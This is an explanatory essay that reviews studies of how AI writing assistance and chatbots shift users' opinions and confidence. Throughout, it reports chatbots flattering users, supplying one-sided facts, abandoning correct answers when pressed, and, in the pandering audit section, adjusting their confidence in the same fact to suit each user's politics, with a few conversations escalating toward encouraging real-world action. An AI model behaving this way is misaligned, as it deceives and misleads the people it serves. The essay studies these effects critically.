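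One participant had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted each of a series of critical suggestions because "they weren't wrong". The piece as a whole ended up arguing something the participant had not set out to argue. The writers felt in control throughout because they could reject or change anything, but they could only choose among the ideas that the model showed them.

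The recorded sessions fit this account. With the critical model, addiction and distraction made up 18.6% of the suggestions and 14.5% of the finished text. Across all topics, the odds that people wrote about a topic in their own words were 1.65 times as high if the model had suggested it. Some of that association must come from people's writing influencing the suggestions, since the model was continuing what they had already typed. But the models were assigned at random, and people with the critical model wrote more about harms than people who wrote alone.

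This matters for the two predictions because it makes borrowed reasons harder to distinguish from self-made ones. Janis and King's speakers also started from someone else's arguments and added their own words. A writer who accepts "social media connects people" and then describes a friend she made online does much the same. Bhat and colleagues suggest that this is how the model's opinion becomes the writer's, though they say their evidence isn't strictly causal.

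It matters less for the manager, since she asked for a whole page and only read it. She would be more like these writers if she edited the page and added the story of the new employee who waited two days for a password. Adding the story might convince her more than anything the chatbot wrote.

### When the model works from the writer's opinion

To find out what a chatbot does to a user's own opinion, researchers have to give it that opinion and see what comes back. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, did this with 1,501 British adults and 100 political propositions. For each of three propositions, participants did the following:

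1. They rated their agreement from 0 to 100, listed their reasons in bullet points and wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words.
2. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT, in versions from mid-2025, received the rating, the bullet points or the paragraph, and wrote its own paragraph from it.
3. They edited the AI's paragraph until it reflected their opinion.
4. They chose which of the two paragraphs they would rather use to explain their opinion to someone.

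Another 10,017 people then rated the paragraphs without being told that AI had written any of them. They rated the writers' opinions as 4.5 points more extreme on a 100-point scale when AI had helped, and the writers as 7.8 points more confident. All three models had similar effects overall, even without an instruction to take a side.

The less the writer supplied, the more the AI changed the impression she gave. Readers rated 20 qualities on 100-point scales, and the average change was 10.5 points when the model had only a rating to work from, 10.2 when it had bullet points, 6.0 when it improved a full paragraph, and 4.8 when it rewrote one. The manager's one-sentence hunch is closer to a rating than to a paragraph.

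Hesitant writers gained the most apparent confidence with AI. Those whose own paragraphs were at the 10th percentile for confidence looked 18.3 points more confident with AI, while those at the 90th percentile gained 2.6 points, so tentative and firm opinions became harder to tell apart. Some of this is probably regression to the mean, because a paragraph that got unusually low ratings by chance would likely score higher on any second version. But regression alone would not raise confidence at both ends.

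Röttger and colleagues call these changes distortions, but they measured them against how the same people came across in their own writing, which may differ from what they thought. Some people may be surer than they sound and write hesitantly because they find writing hard. The writers' behaviour gives some support to this reading. They left 77% of the AI paragraphs unedited and preferred the AI's version to their own in 63% of cases. In about half of those cases, they said it reflected their opinion better.

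However, the writers said they didn't want AI to make their opinions look more extreme, rating that change 35 for acceptability on average, compared with 81 for making their writing clearer. Not knowing that AI tends to make opinions seem more extreme doesn't seem to explain why they approved the paragraphs anyway. In a second study with 669 writers, a warning about this changed neither how often people edited the text nor how often they preferred it.

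A third study suggests that people like qualities that accompany the extremity. Telling the model to preserve the writer's position didn't help. The researchers then had it produce several drafts and used trained programs to pick the one likely to sound closest to the writer's own position. This cut the added extremity from 7.4 points to 3.4, but the share of cases in which writers preferred the AI's paragraph fell from 58.9% to 48.8%. The chosen drafts also made the writers seem less clear and less confident. Readers tend to see clear, confident writers as extreme, so it is difficult to make writers seem less extreme while keeping the impression of clarity and confidence.

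All of this concerns how writers look to other people. The manager only suspected that remote work might be eroding productivity, but if her page states that it "is steadily eroding" productivity, her boss may take her for a firm opponent. The saying-is-believing experiments suggest that she might also become one, since she has put her name to the stronger statement. But people in those experiments wrote the slanted description themselves, and she only approved the model's wording.

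A separate study makes it plausible that the page would affect her. In it, 7,996 readers rated their agreement with propositions before and after reading a paragraph about them. AI-assisted paragraphs moved readers 1.41 points further toward the writer's side than unaided ones did. The difference was 2.87 points when the AI had greatly changed how the writer came across, and there was no reliable difference when it had changed this little. The manager is also a reader of her page, and a sympathetic one. But the study's readers were reading strangers' opinions, so the result may not apply to someone reading her own.

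People who write with AI seem to think it improves their arguments. Li, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying a Level-up Pathway for AI-assisted Counterspeech through Elaboration*, had 550 people write replies to posts sceptical of vaccines. People who wrote alone rated the effectiveness of their replies at 5.69 out of 7, while the three groups with AI rated theirs between 5.98 and 6.16. The AI groups felt the tone was less their own. But only the group with an open-ended chatbot gave their replies a lower rating for reflecting their real thoughts than people who wrote alone did, and that rating was still 5.91, compared with 6.35.

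So most people with AI thought their argument was stronger and still expressed their own view. The second prediction assumes this, but a person can think her argument has improved without becoming surer of its conclusion. People with AI were also no more willing to post their replies, despite the better ratings.

### Forgetting whose idea it was

If the manager forgets that the chatbot supplied the point about new staff and thinks she noticed it herself, she may treat it as an observation from her own office and give it more than the modest weight it deserves.

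In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2026) tested how well people remember where their ideas came from. They asked 184 people for ideas on practical problems, such as how to reduce plastic waste in the oceans. Each person produced 40 ideas of a few words and then wrote a sentence about each. A chatbot helped with half the ideas and half the sentences, so that people had help with both steps, only one, or neither. About a week later, participants saw their sentences again, mixed with unfamiliar ones. For each sentence they remembered working on, they said whether they had come up with the idea alone or with the AI's help, and how sure they were.

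| Source of the idea | Source of the sentence | Idea's source identified correctly | Average confidence (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant | Participant | 92% | 85 |
| Participant | AI | 64% | 80 |
| AI | Participant | 38% | 80 |
| AI | AI | 79% | 79 |

When people had put an AI idea into their own words, they usually claimed the idea as their own a week later, so their answers were less accurate than a coin toss. They were about as confident in these answers as in their answers about other AI-assisted work. In the two mixed cases, where the idea came from the person and the wording from the AI or the reverse, confidence did not predict whether they were right.

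People also credited the AI with about a third of their own ideas when it had written the sentence. The study's design may partly explain these mistakes. People saw only the sentence, and 58% of them said that style could help them work out who had written it. A sentence that sounded like their own suggested that the idea was theirs too. Zindulka and colleagues estimate that people remembered where an idea came from only 39% of the time and otherwise guessed.

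The danger for the manager may therefore depend on what she does with the page. If she files it away and rereads it in a month, she may remember from its style where it came from. But if she explains the handover problem to her boss in her own words, she is in the same position as the people who got only 38% right. If she later remembers the chatbot's reason as something she saw happen, and gives it a likelihood ratio of 2, that alone would raise her confidence from 60% to 75%.

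The experiment used solutions to practical problems, which participants had little reason to feel strongly about. People might remember better who first thought of an argument they care about, or they might be more eager to claim it as their own.

### Is writing part of thinking?

Some people would object that the manager's mistake was asking for the page in the first place, because they believe that people find out what they think by writing. Tim Requarth presents both sides in The Transmitter's *Betting blind on AI and the scientific mind*. He describes a scientist whose research plan seems clear until she tries to write it down. The logic keeps failing, and after an hour she realises that the problem is her reasoning, not her wording. A chatbot would have given her a readable version in seconds, and she might never have found the gap.

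The economist Deirdre McCloskey made a stronger claim in 1985, that content and expression can't be separated. On this view, an author discovers the details of an argument only by writing it out, and often finds that its foundations are faulty. If so, a user who hasn't written out an argument doesn't yet have a finished thought for a chatbot to put into words.

Fourie (2026), in *Writing Is Not Thinking*, replies that "writing" covers at least seven tasks and that people can safely hand over some of them. The tasks include putting settled content into grammatical sentences, making a vague idea explicit enough to inspect, producing alternative versions, and deciding which claims have support. A researcher who knows what she found but writes English slowly loses little if AI produces the sentences, but a historian who asks for a draft before she has stated her problem hands over the work that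 would have formed her judgment. Fourie accepts McCloskey's point about this second kind of writing, so the two disagree less than the title suggests.

Fourie also argues that faster drafting can improve thinking. Suppose an author has forty hours, and each new version of her argument takes seven hours to write and one to check. She can test five versions. If AI cuts the writing to one hour, she can test twenty. The manager could likewise ask for one page blaming the new software and another blaming the staff who left. But the gain depends on judging each version fairly. Fourie suspects that people favour later versions that resemble the first draft they read, though nobody has tested this with scholars. If Fourie is right, a first draft that supports the manager's hunch would bias the manager towards later versions that also support it.

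Most of the evidence supporting the defenders of writing comes from schools. Fourie cites a pooled analysis of 56 experiments in which writing about a subject improved learning by about 0.30 standard deviations. He also describes an experiment with almost a thousand secondary-school students. Those given GPT-4 solved more maths problems while they had it, but once they lost access, they did 17% worse than students who had never had it. A version that gave hints instead of answers mostly avoided this loss. The result depends on how people use AI, as with the adults in the previous section who learned more with it than without it.

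Requarth points out that there is no direct evidence on working scientists. He also suggests that the benefit may come from making an idea explicit, in which case talking it through with a colleague, or possibly a chatbot, could work as well as writing. From his own experience, he doubts that people can tell when they are skipping something important, because being stuck on a sentence feels the same whether the writer is tired, can't find the right word or has a gap in the argument.

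Even if writing is part of thinking, it isn't always a good check on confidence. Janis and King's speakers and the people who explained the firefighter cases did the work themselves, and they ended up more confident than the evidence justified. The kind of writing may matter more than who does it. In the policy experiments, explaining exposed gaps that listing reasons did not. The manager might talk herself up to 75% by listing her own reasons, with no chatbot involved, but she would be more likely to notice a step she couldn't fill in if she tried to write out how a slow handover turns into lost output.

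## Experiments with chatbots that take the user's side

After reading the page, the manager might discuss remote work with the chatbot, and it might agree with everything she says. Several research teams have studied conversations like this by giving some people an agreeable chatbot and others a critical one, then comparing what they believed afterwards.

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, by Steve Rathje and colleagues, did this for political opinions in three experiments with 3,285 people. Hedrih describes the first, in which 1,083 Americans had a short chat with GPT-4o. The researchers divided them into four groups:

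- One group discussed gun control with the default model.
- Another discussed it with a chatbot that had instructions to validate and affirm their views.
- A third discussed it with a chatbot that had instructions to question their beliefs and open them up to other perspectives.
- The control group talked about owning dogs and cats.

Before and after the chat, everyone rated how much they agreed with gun control and how certain they were of that view, so the experiment measured extremity and certainty separately.

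Iyer (2025) reports in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* that the agreeable chatbot raised extremity by 2.68 percentage points and certainty by 4.04. The disagreeable chatbot lowered extremity by 2.28 points compared with the control group. The paper's abstract says that disagreeable chatbots also lowered certainty, but doesn't say compared with what, so it is less clear that arguing with a chatbot left people less certain than chatting about pets would have.

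These effects are small. A four-point rise would take the manager's confidence from 60% to 64%, not to 75%. But many Americans have heard arguments about gun control for years, so a recent hunch like hers might move more than their views on that issue.

The default model, which is the one people actually use, did not reliably make attitudes more extreme, although the researchers had predicted that it would. Conlon and Schwardmann likewise read the paper as finding no effect of standard models, and Iyer concludes that GPT-4o did not behave like a sycophantic chatbot by default in this experiment. Default models can behave differently on other subjects. In the number puzzle, for example, one mostly confirmed people's guesses. The default model may also have had a small effect here that went undetected. Even explicitly instructing the model to agree moved extremity by less than three points,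 and an experiment with roughly 270 people in each group could have missed an effect half that size.

### Facts or praise

An agreeable chatbot usually does two things at once. It praises the user's thinking, and it supplies facts that support her view. Rathje and colleagues designed their third experiment to find out which of these matters. (The second had repeated the first with GPT-5 and 1,019 people, on abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.)

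They recruited 1,183 people, used GPT-5, Claude and Gemini, and dropped the default condition. The agreeable chatbots either gave facts or only validated the user, and the disagreeable ones either gave facts or only disagreed. An agreeable chatbot that gave facts might tell the manager that new staff at one company took longer to learn their jobs after it went remote. One that only validated her might say that her frustration makes sense and that she has clearly thought hard about the problem.

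When the chatbots gave facts, people had more extreme attitudes after talking to the one that agreed with them than after talking to the one that disagreed. Iyer reports no such difference when the chatbots gave no facts. Rathje and colleagues conclude that one-sided facts explain the effects on extremity and certainty, and that validation explains how much people enjoyed the chat.

There was no sign that the chatbot that only validated people's opinions left them more extreme than the one that only disagreed. Language models write fluently whether or not they cite facts, so fluent agreement alone does not seem to be enough to harden opinions. The facts seem to account for most of the effect on people's opinions.

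But replies that contain facts are usually also longer and more detailed. Steyvers and colleagues found that people trust longer explanations even when length doesn't indicate accuracy, so some of the effect could have come from the replies looking well supported.

Part of the gap may also have come from the disagreeable chatbots. In the first experiment, the two chatbots left people about five points apart in extremity, and the disagreeable one accounted for nearly half of that difference. Facts against people's views may have softened those views as much as facts in favour hardened them. One gap can also reach statistical significance while another of similar size misses it, so the contrast between the chatbots with facts and those without is convincing only if the two gaps differ reliably from each other.

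If the conclusion is right, a user who has learned to ignore flattery can still become overconfident. The manager can easily dismiss "What a thoughtful question", but it is harder to correct for a one-sided selection of true facts. Such selections also raised belief in the conspiracy theories that Costello and colleagues studied.

### Who was right in a quarrel

Cheng and colleagues studied personal conflicts, where people often want a chatbot to take their side. They first measured how often 11 models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do, and report that the models did so 49% more often than people did.

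That 49 percent figure seems to be the average of three numbers: a 48-point gap between models and humans on general requests for advice, a 51-point gap on posts about quarrels, and a 47% endorsement rate for statements about harmful acts such as forging a signature. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* took it to mean that a model is 49 percent more likely than a human to affirm the user's view, which understates the difference. In the paper's chart, as The Decoder describes it, humans affirmed the user 39% of the time on general requests for advice, and the models' rates were 38 to 55 percentage points higher. The models affirmed the user on about 87% of those requests, more than twice as often as people.

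Because of two choices by the researchers, these numbers may look worse than they would in ordinary use. The researchers took the posts about quarrels from a Reddit forum where strangers vote on whether the writer was in the wrong. They kept only posts where the vote went against the writer, so the human approval rate for these posts was zero by design. They also counted only replies that clearly affirmed the user's action or clearly didn't. For the typical model, that was 885 of the 3,027 replies to general requests for advice.

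Three experiments with 2,405 people then tested the effects of such replies. In two of them, people imagined that they had written a particular Reddit post. Voters had judged the post's writer to be in the wrong, but the participants did not know this. They read a reply that either endorsed the writer's behaviour or agreed with the voters. In the third experiment, people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. Afterwards, everyone rated from 1 to 7 how far they were in the right and how willing they were to make amends, for instance by apologising.

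| Experiment | People | Belief in being right, agreeing minus disapproving reply | Willingness to make amends, agreeing minus disapproving reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, varying tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, varying the label | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effects are much larger than those on gun control. People had less outside information, since there is no public debate about a quarrel between two friends, and a chatbot given only one side can easily leave out the other. The agreeing replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view. In their messages to the other person, 75% of people who got disapproving replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who got agreeing ones.

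The first experiment also varied tone, with some replies warm, informal and human-sounding and others neutral and machine-like. The difference did not significantly affect how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. Tone is not the same as eloquence, but the result fits Rathje and colleagues' finding that what the chatbot says matters more than how pleasantly it says it.

In the second experiment, the researchers told half of the participants that a person had written the reply and the other half that an AI had. Participants trusted the writer more and rated the same reply as better when they thought a person had written it, but the label had no significant effect on their judgment of the conflict. So a reader can think less of a source and still be swayed by it just as much. The manager may sincerely tell her colleagues that she is skeptical of everything the chatbot writes,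 even though she hasn't discounted any of it.

### The missing comparison

These experiments don't show that an agreeable chatbot makes people surer than they would have been without one. Tappin points out in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* that the disapproving chatbot in one of Cheng and colleagues' experiments had instructions to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Without an agreeable chatbot, few people would have taken their quarrel to an adviser like that. They might have gone to a friend or spouse, who could be just as supportive, or brooded over it alone.

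In the live chats, Cheng and colleagues' agreeing chatbot endorsed users about as often as leading commercial models do, so the experiment gives a fair idea of how people's judgments would differ if today's models became severe critics. This is useful for people who design chatbots, but less useful for deciding whether the manager should have used one at all.

A neutral chatbot is an imperfect comparison because, as Cheng and colleagues found, people often take neutral replies as approval. Someone who describes a row with her sister may well conclude that she did nothing wrong if the chatbot doesn't object. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) still used a neutral chatbot, instructed to present several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing, because affirming people and challenging them may each have effects of their own. Two of its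 studies also included a challenging chatbot. A neutral chatbot also isn't equivalent to a no-AI control, since it gives people perspectives they might not have thought of.

### Bias is easier to see in a critic

Rathje and colleagues instructed both their agreeable and their disagreeable chatbots to take a side, but people viewed the disagreeable ones as highly biased and the agreeable ones as unbiased. Cheng and colleagues' participants likewise often described the agreeing chatbot as "objective", "fair" or "honest". In their experiment with the human and AI labels, the agreeing reply had a stronger effect on people who thought its source was objective. The researchers did not control who thought this, so seeing the source as objective might be a result of being persuaded as much as a cause of it.

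Trusting a source more when it agrees with you is sometimes reasonable. Someone who is nearly certain that the Earth is round should think less of an adviser who denies it. But a hunch gives much weaker grounds for judging an adviser, and a chatbot may also agree with everybody.

Suppose the manager, at 60%, thinks the chatbot is equally likely to be one of three things: a good adviser who is right 80% of the time, a guesser, or a yes-man. If it agrees with her, the chance that it is a good adviser should fall from 33% to 27%, because a yes-man was certain to agree. If it disagrees, the chance should rise to 47%, because a yes-man would never have done so. Even if she had started out 95% sure, the chance would stay at about a third either way. So she has no good reason to trust the chatbot more for agreeing with her, and people in these experiments did the reverse of what this calculation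 recommends. (They did have a point about the disagreeable chatbots, which would have argued with anyone.)

*Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (Song, 2026) compared chatbots that reinforced people's opinions, opposed them or gave a balanced view. People trusted the reinforcing and balanced chatbots more than the opposing ones, so disagreement may lower trust rather than agreement raising it. Participants then talked with another person and seemed to adopt the chatbot's manner. The share of agreeable expressions in those conversations was 49% after a reinforcing chatbot, 39% after a balanced one and 31% after an opposing one.

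Subtle agreement may be the hardest kind to detect. The University of Florida's *How does AI sycophancy affect user trust?* describes a study by Sun and Wang in which people often found an AI more authentic when it moved its stance toward theirs in a neutral tone, but were better at recognising excessive flattery. The study concerned self-driving cars, and according to Conlon and Schwardmann, participants' attitudes stayed largely unchanged. Trusting an agreeable chatbot doesn't always mean becoming surer of the opinion it agrees with.

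### The same fact with different confidence

In Rathje and colleagues' third experiment, chatbots gave one-sided facts because researchers told them to take a side. In *AI Pandering*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2026) looked at whether ChatGPT and Grok do something similar without such instructions. They had language models play users with different political outlooks and talk with the two chatbots about immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety. The simulated users never stated their ideology, so the chatbots had to infer it from the users' messages.

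Both systems adapted to the user they seemed to be talking to. They moved toward the user's initial viewpoint in 60% to 90% of conversations and recommended different news sources to users with different politics. They also expressed more or less confidence in the same facts depending on the user. They adapted quickly, and most strongly to users with extreme views. A few conversations escalated until the system encouraged the user to act on those views in the real world.

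The varying confidence may be the most important of these findings, because readers rely on such cues. In Steyvers and colleagues' experiments, people trusted an answer more when it began "I am sure". That trust is sensible when a chatbot's wording follows the strength of the evidence. But if a chatbot calls a vaccine's safety record "well established" when it talks to a supporter and "still debated" when it talks to a sceptic, its wording follows the listener's opinion, and each listener may mistake her own confidence for an independent assessment. Both could leave with the same fact and with what they see as better reasons for opposite conclusions.

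This audit is hard to reconcile with the default model's lack of effect on opinions about gun control. The studies used different topics and measured different things, and simulated users may reveal their politics more plainly than real ones do. Bisbee and colleagues measured only what the chatbots wrote, so the audit can't show that anyone's beliefs changed. Perhaps the default model did lean toward users' views in the gun control chats, but not enough to change their opinions.

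### A chatbot with instructions to be accurate

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared four versions of a chatbot running on GPT-5.4-mini. The default version had no added instructions. The "objective" version had instructions to put accuracy before agreement. It judged the user's claims on their merits and kept its position unless the user gave it a good reason to change. A mildly agreeable version could still raise concerns gently, and a strongly agreeable version supported the user even at the expense of the facts.

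Naveed and Fain first ran the four versions through standard tests. When a question mentioned the user's opinion and offered two answers, the default model chose the one that matched the opinion between 72% and 80% of the time, depending on the set of questions, compared with about 50% for a neutral model. In another test, a simulated user kept insisting on a wrong answer. The objective version still gave the right answer at the end 81.9% of the time, the default model 59.6% and the strongly agreeable version 8.7%. So if the manager challenged an unwelcome answer a few times, a default model like this one would often drop it, and the change wouldn't be much evidence that she was right.

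The default model also gave more positive feedback on a poem, an argument or a piece of mathematics if the user wrote that she really liked it. This happened in 94.7% of the comparisons where there was any difference, and in 65.2% for the objective version.

Then 200 people each discussed three proposals with one of the versions. The proposals were stronger content moderation on social media, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics. Participants gave their opinion and their confidence in it before and after each discussion, which averaged about three and a half exchanges.

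| Version | Ended with a stronger opinion | Ended less confident |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | 19.0% | 13.9% |
| Default | 28.3% | 3.6% |
| Mildly agreeable | 28.0% | 7.0% |
| Strongly agreeable | 26.4% | 9.7% |

Across all the discussions, confidence rose by an average of 0.38 points on a five-point scale, and this change did not differ significantly between versions. But the odds that people ended up less confident were about five times as high with the objective version as with the default. That estimate is uncertain (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 13.6), and the test across all four versions was just short of significance after Naveed and Fain corrected for the number of outcomes they measured.

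These results suggest that a default model mainly differs from a more critical one by giving people second thoughts less often. The number puzzle showed a similar pattern. Telling the model to agree made little further difference, perhaps because it was already so agreeable by default. But the study had only about 50 people per version, so it could have missed moderate differences.

People rated the objective version lower for respect than the strongly agreeable version (3.66 out of 5, compared with 4.47) and lower for trust than the default (3.73, compared with 4.26). Making the default more agreeable did not reliably improve its ratings, which fits Conlon and Schwardmann's finding that people don't want ever more sycophancy. The instructions changed the chatbot's warmth along with its willingness to disagree, so people may have disliked the objective version's manner rather than its opinions.

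The same four versions also gave 198 other people feedback on their own draft emails. The final emails were about equally good whichever version people had used, so agreeable feedback did no visible harm. However, the emails were short complaints about noisy neighbours, which leave less room for serious mistakes than a research idea or a business plan.

### More confident or overconfident?

Naveed and Fain's participants became more confident, but the study doesn't show that they became too confident. The proposals have no agreed right answer, and the study lacked a no-AI control. Some of the increase may have been justified, since even an agreeable chatbot can tell people things they didn't know.

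We can argue that people became too certain about gun control without settling who is right. Suppose 50 people think a particular gun law reduces deaths, 50 think it doesn't, and each is 70% sure. Whether or not the law reduces deaths, 50 of them are right. If agreeable chatbots then raise everyone's confidence to 74% and nobody changes sides, average confidence rises by four percentage points while accuracy stays at 50%, so the group as a whole has become more overconfident.

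Rathje and colleagues recruited fairly balanced numbers of Democrats and Republicans, but the argument also requires both camps to have become more certain, and it works only for claims that are true or false. Their participants rated their support for gun control, which depends partly on values. A supporter and an opponent could both become more certain of what they value without either making a mistake. Dorst's work on calibration also shows that a group can be overconfident even if each member responded sensibly to what she was told. A person who hears five true facts in favour of her view, and doesn't know that the chatbot left out five others, may have done nothing wrong. People took agreeable chatbots to be unbiased, which suggests that many of them were in this position.

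A similar argument applies to quarrels. Naveed and Fain gave their chatbots 1,591 pairs of stories that described the same conflict from opposite sides. The default model told both parties that they were not in the wrong in 24.6% of the pairs, and the strongly agreeable version did so in 62.7%. If two sisters each consult such a chatbot and each becomes surer that the other is to blame, at least one of them has moved further from the truth. Sometimes, though, neither party has done anything wrong, and the chatbot's answer to both is correct.

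Reddit voters had judged the writer to be in the wrong in the conflicts that Cheng and colleagues asked people to imagine, which provides a rough standard for assessing participants' answers. People who read the agreeing reply ended up further from that verdict than people who read the disapproving one. If the voters were right, the first group's judgments were less accurate. But the scale measured how far people thought they were in the right, not how sure they were of it.

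Rathje and colleagues' agreeable chatbots raised people's opinions of themselves, which may be the clearest case of unwarranted confidence in these experiments. A brief chat about politics reveals very little about how a person's empathy compares with other people's, and a chatbot instructed to validate everyone would have praised her whatever she was like. Its praise has a likelihood ratio of about 1, so it should not have changed her opinion of herself.

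## Experiments in which talking to a model moderates views

Conlon and Schwardmann found that people moved closer together after talking to a chatbot about a decision. Across thirty decisions, people told the chatbot which way they leaned, talked to it for three minutes and then decided. If the manager leaned toward requiring her team to be in the office four days a week, and a colleague in the same job leaned toward one, this result suggests that talking to the chatbot would bring them closer together. We might expect them to end up further apart if the chatbot favours whatever the user favours.

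They recruited 1,510 Americans in March 2026 and gave each of them ten tasks. Some tasks had a right answer, such as working out a tax bill. Others depended on preferences, such as how much of $3 to send to a stranger, or whether to support a policy that raises household incomes by $5,000 but causes 10% inflation. Each task followed the same steps:

1. Participants read the problem, answered two questions to show they had understood it, and said which of two directions they were leaning.
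2. In about a third of the tasks, chosen at random, they went straight to the decision. In the rest they first chatted with GPT-4o or GPT-5.2 for two and a half to four minutes. A ready-made opening message, which they could edit, told the chatbot which way they leaned.
3. They made their decision and said how certain they were about it.

The baseline chatbot had instructions to be friendly and brief. A more sycophantic version had one extra instruction, to help people feel confident in their leaning and their reasons.

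In the average baseline conversation, 62% of the considerations the chatbot raised supported the user's side. Yet the gap between people who leaned in opposite directions was 0.22 standard deviations smaller than it was without a chat, a reduction of about a fifth. Both groups moved by similar amounts. If the manager and her colleague would have chosen four days and one day without a chat, a shift of this size would bring them to about 3.7 and 1.3 days, respectively.

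The gap narrowed in 25 of the 30 tasks, though often by too little to rule out chance. Only a question about the price of coffee showed any sign of people moving apart. Part of the average effect may be an artefact of three tasks with only two options, where people who answer more randomly will look more moderate. When Conlon and Schwardmann used people's certainty instead of their choices in those three tasks, the overall narrowing fell to 0.13 standard deviations, which is still unlikely to be chance. In the moral tasks alone it was 0.07, too small to distinguish from zero.

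With the more sycophantic chatbot, 77% of the considerations supported the user. Compared with no chat, talking to it barely narrowed the gap between people's decisions, but didn't widen it. So the extra sycophancy pushed people toward their original leanings by roughly enough to cancel the moderating effect of the conversation.

Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 experts from economics, psychology, computer science and related fields, and 82.3% predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would push people's views further apart. Only 10% predicted that it would narrow the gap as much as it did. The experts had just answered questions about sycophancy, which may have made them expect more harm from it.

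Of the 102 other models the researchers tested, 73.5% favoured the user's side less than the baseline version did, and there was no upward trend in sycophancy after 2024. The result would be less reassuring if commercial chatbots were more sycophantic than the baseline, or were becoming so. Participants didn't seem to want more flattery. They rated the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to choose it again, though this last difference could be due to chance. But both chatbots flattered people, so the comparison can't show whether people would prefer one that didn't.

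### More certain, but by the right amount?

An earlier version of the paper called the result "depolarization", and Conlon and Schwardmann now call it "convergence". We can't tell from either word whether people became overconfident. For example, the manager could settle on three days instead of four and be far too sure that three is right.

The researchers always asked people how certain they were that the best decision was close to the one they had made, for instance within ten cents of the amount they gave away. In most tasks they also asked how certain people were of the general direction, such as whether the best amount was above or below $1.50. The second question is closer to asking how sure the manager is of her hunch.

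The table shows each chatbot's effect compared with no chat, in standard deviations. The figures adjust for differences between people and tasks, so the first differs slightly from the 0.22 above.

| Outcome | Baseline chatbot | More sycophantic chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between opposed groups' decisions | −0.21 | −0.04 (could be chance) |
| Gap between their confidence about the right direction | −0.05 (could be chance) | +0.12 |
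| Size of errors, tasks with a right answer | −0.12 | −0.04 (could be chance) |
| Certainty about the decision, tasks with a right answer | +0.14 | +0.17 |
| Certainty about the decision, other tasks | +0.12 | +0.19 |

With the baseline chatbot, certainty seems to have risen about as much as errors shrank, but the two changes aren't directly comparable because certainty is how sure people felt and error is how far their answers were from the truth. Suppose that, without a chat, people are on average 60% certain that their answer is close enough, and 40% of them are right. If a chat raises these figures to 64% and 44%, people are exactly as overconfident as before, but if it raises them to 64% and 41%, they are more overconfident. Average error could fall in either case, for example because the chatbot talked a few people out of wild guesses. To check calibration, we would need the share of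 answers that were close enough, with and without a chat.

The more sycophantic chatbot gave fewer facts and mentioned the right answer less often, yet people's certainty rose at least as much. On tasks without a right answer, certainty rose by 0.19 standard deviations, compared with 0.12 for the less sycophantic chatbot, and this difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. So people can become surer while learning less. It is less clear that accuracy suffered, because the improvement with the more sycophantic chatbot was 0.04 in one analysis but 0.10 in a simpler one.

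This chatbot also made people slightly more confident in the direction they had leaned, by about 0.06 standard deviations in each group. Their decisions did not become more extreme. If confidence had a standard deviation of 25 points, the increase would be 1.5 points, a tenth of the manager's.

Some of the increase in certainty may have been reasonable. Someone who remembers and accounts for the risk that her gift might get lost on the way has grounds for feeling more settled. Some of the increase may have come from spending three more minutes on the problem. The researchers checked whether the extra time explained the convergence, but not whether it made people more certain.

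### Do people allow for flattery?

Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people expect a chatbot to be sycophantic and correct for it. In their mathematical model, two users start with different estimates of some quantity. The AI has an estimate of its own, which is informative but imperfect. It reports that estimate to each user after shifting it toward her leaning by an amount *β*. She doesn't know *β*, but she knows its average across chatbots, *β̄*, and subtracts that from the shift. She then combines the corrected report with her own estimate, giving the report a weight *w*. If the users started a distance *D* apart, then:

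*change in distance = w × [2(β − β̄) − D]*

Suppose the manager thinks remote work lowers output by 10% and her colleague thinks it raises output by 10%, so they start 20 points apart. The chatbot's own estimate is a 2% loss, but it shifts this four points toward each person's view, giving the manager a figure of a 6% loss and her colleague a 2% gain. If both expect a four-point shift, both can work out that the actual estimate is a 2% loss. Each then averages that with their own estimate, so the manager ends up at a 6% loss and her colleague at a 4% gain, which halves the distance between them to 10 points.

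But people in this model can converge even if they don't correct for flattery. If the manager takes "6% lower" at face value, she moves to 8% lower. If her colleague takes "2% higher" the same way, the colleague moves to 6% higher. They are now 14 points apart, down from 20. Trusting users move apart only if the chatbot shifts its estimate by more than half the original distance between them, which here is ten points. So the convergence in the experiment doesn't show that people corrected for flattery, since the chatbot may simply have been less one-sided than they were.

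The researchers' other evidence is that people who used AI at least weekly converged more than those who used it less (0.26 standard deviations compared with 0.10), perhaps because experience had taught them to expect flattery. But frequent users also found the chats more useful, so they may have given the chatbot's views more weight, which would also make them converge.

The results for the more sycophantic chatbot fit the second explanation better, although the estimates are too imprecise to be conclusive. If occasional users failed to correct for flattery, they should also have converged less than frequent users with this chatbot, and by a similar amount. Instead, the gap shrank by 0.03 in both groups.

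The model also incorrectly predicts users' certainty on the tasks without a right answer. In the model, a user's certainty depends on how reliable she thinks the report is, not on whether it agrees with her, so a more flattering report should leave her no more certain than a less flattering one. On these tasks, the more flattering report left people more certain, so agreement seems to reassure people in a way that the model doesn't include.

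People probably also don't know how much chatbots flatter them. In the experiments by Rathje and colleagues, people saw agreeable chatbots as unbiased. Even people who know how good an adviser is may not use that knowledge. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) reports an experiment in which some participants received information about an AI adviser's accuracy. For one type of recommendation, which was right 73% of the time, these participants estimated its accuracy at 71% on average, while the others estimated 65%. But the two groups revised their beliefs in much the same way after getting the AI's advice.

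### Conversations that weaken false beliefs

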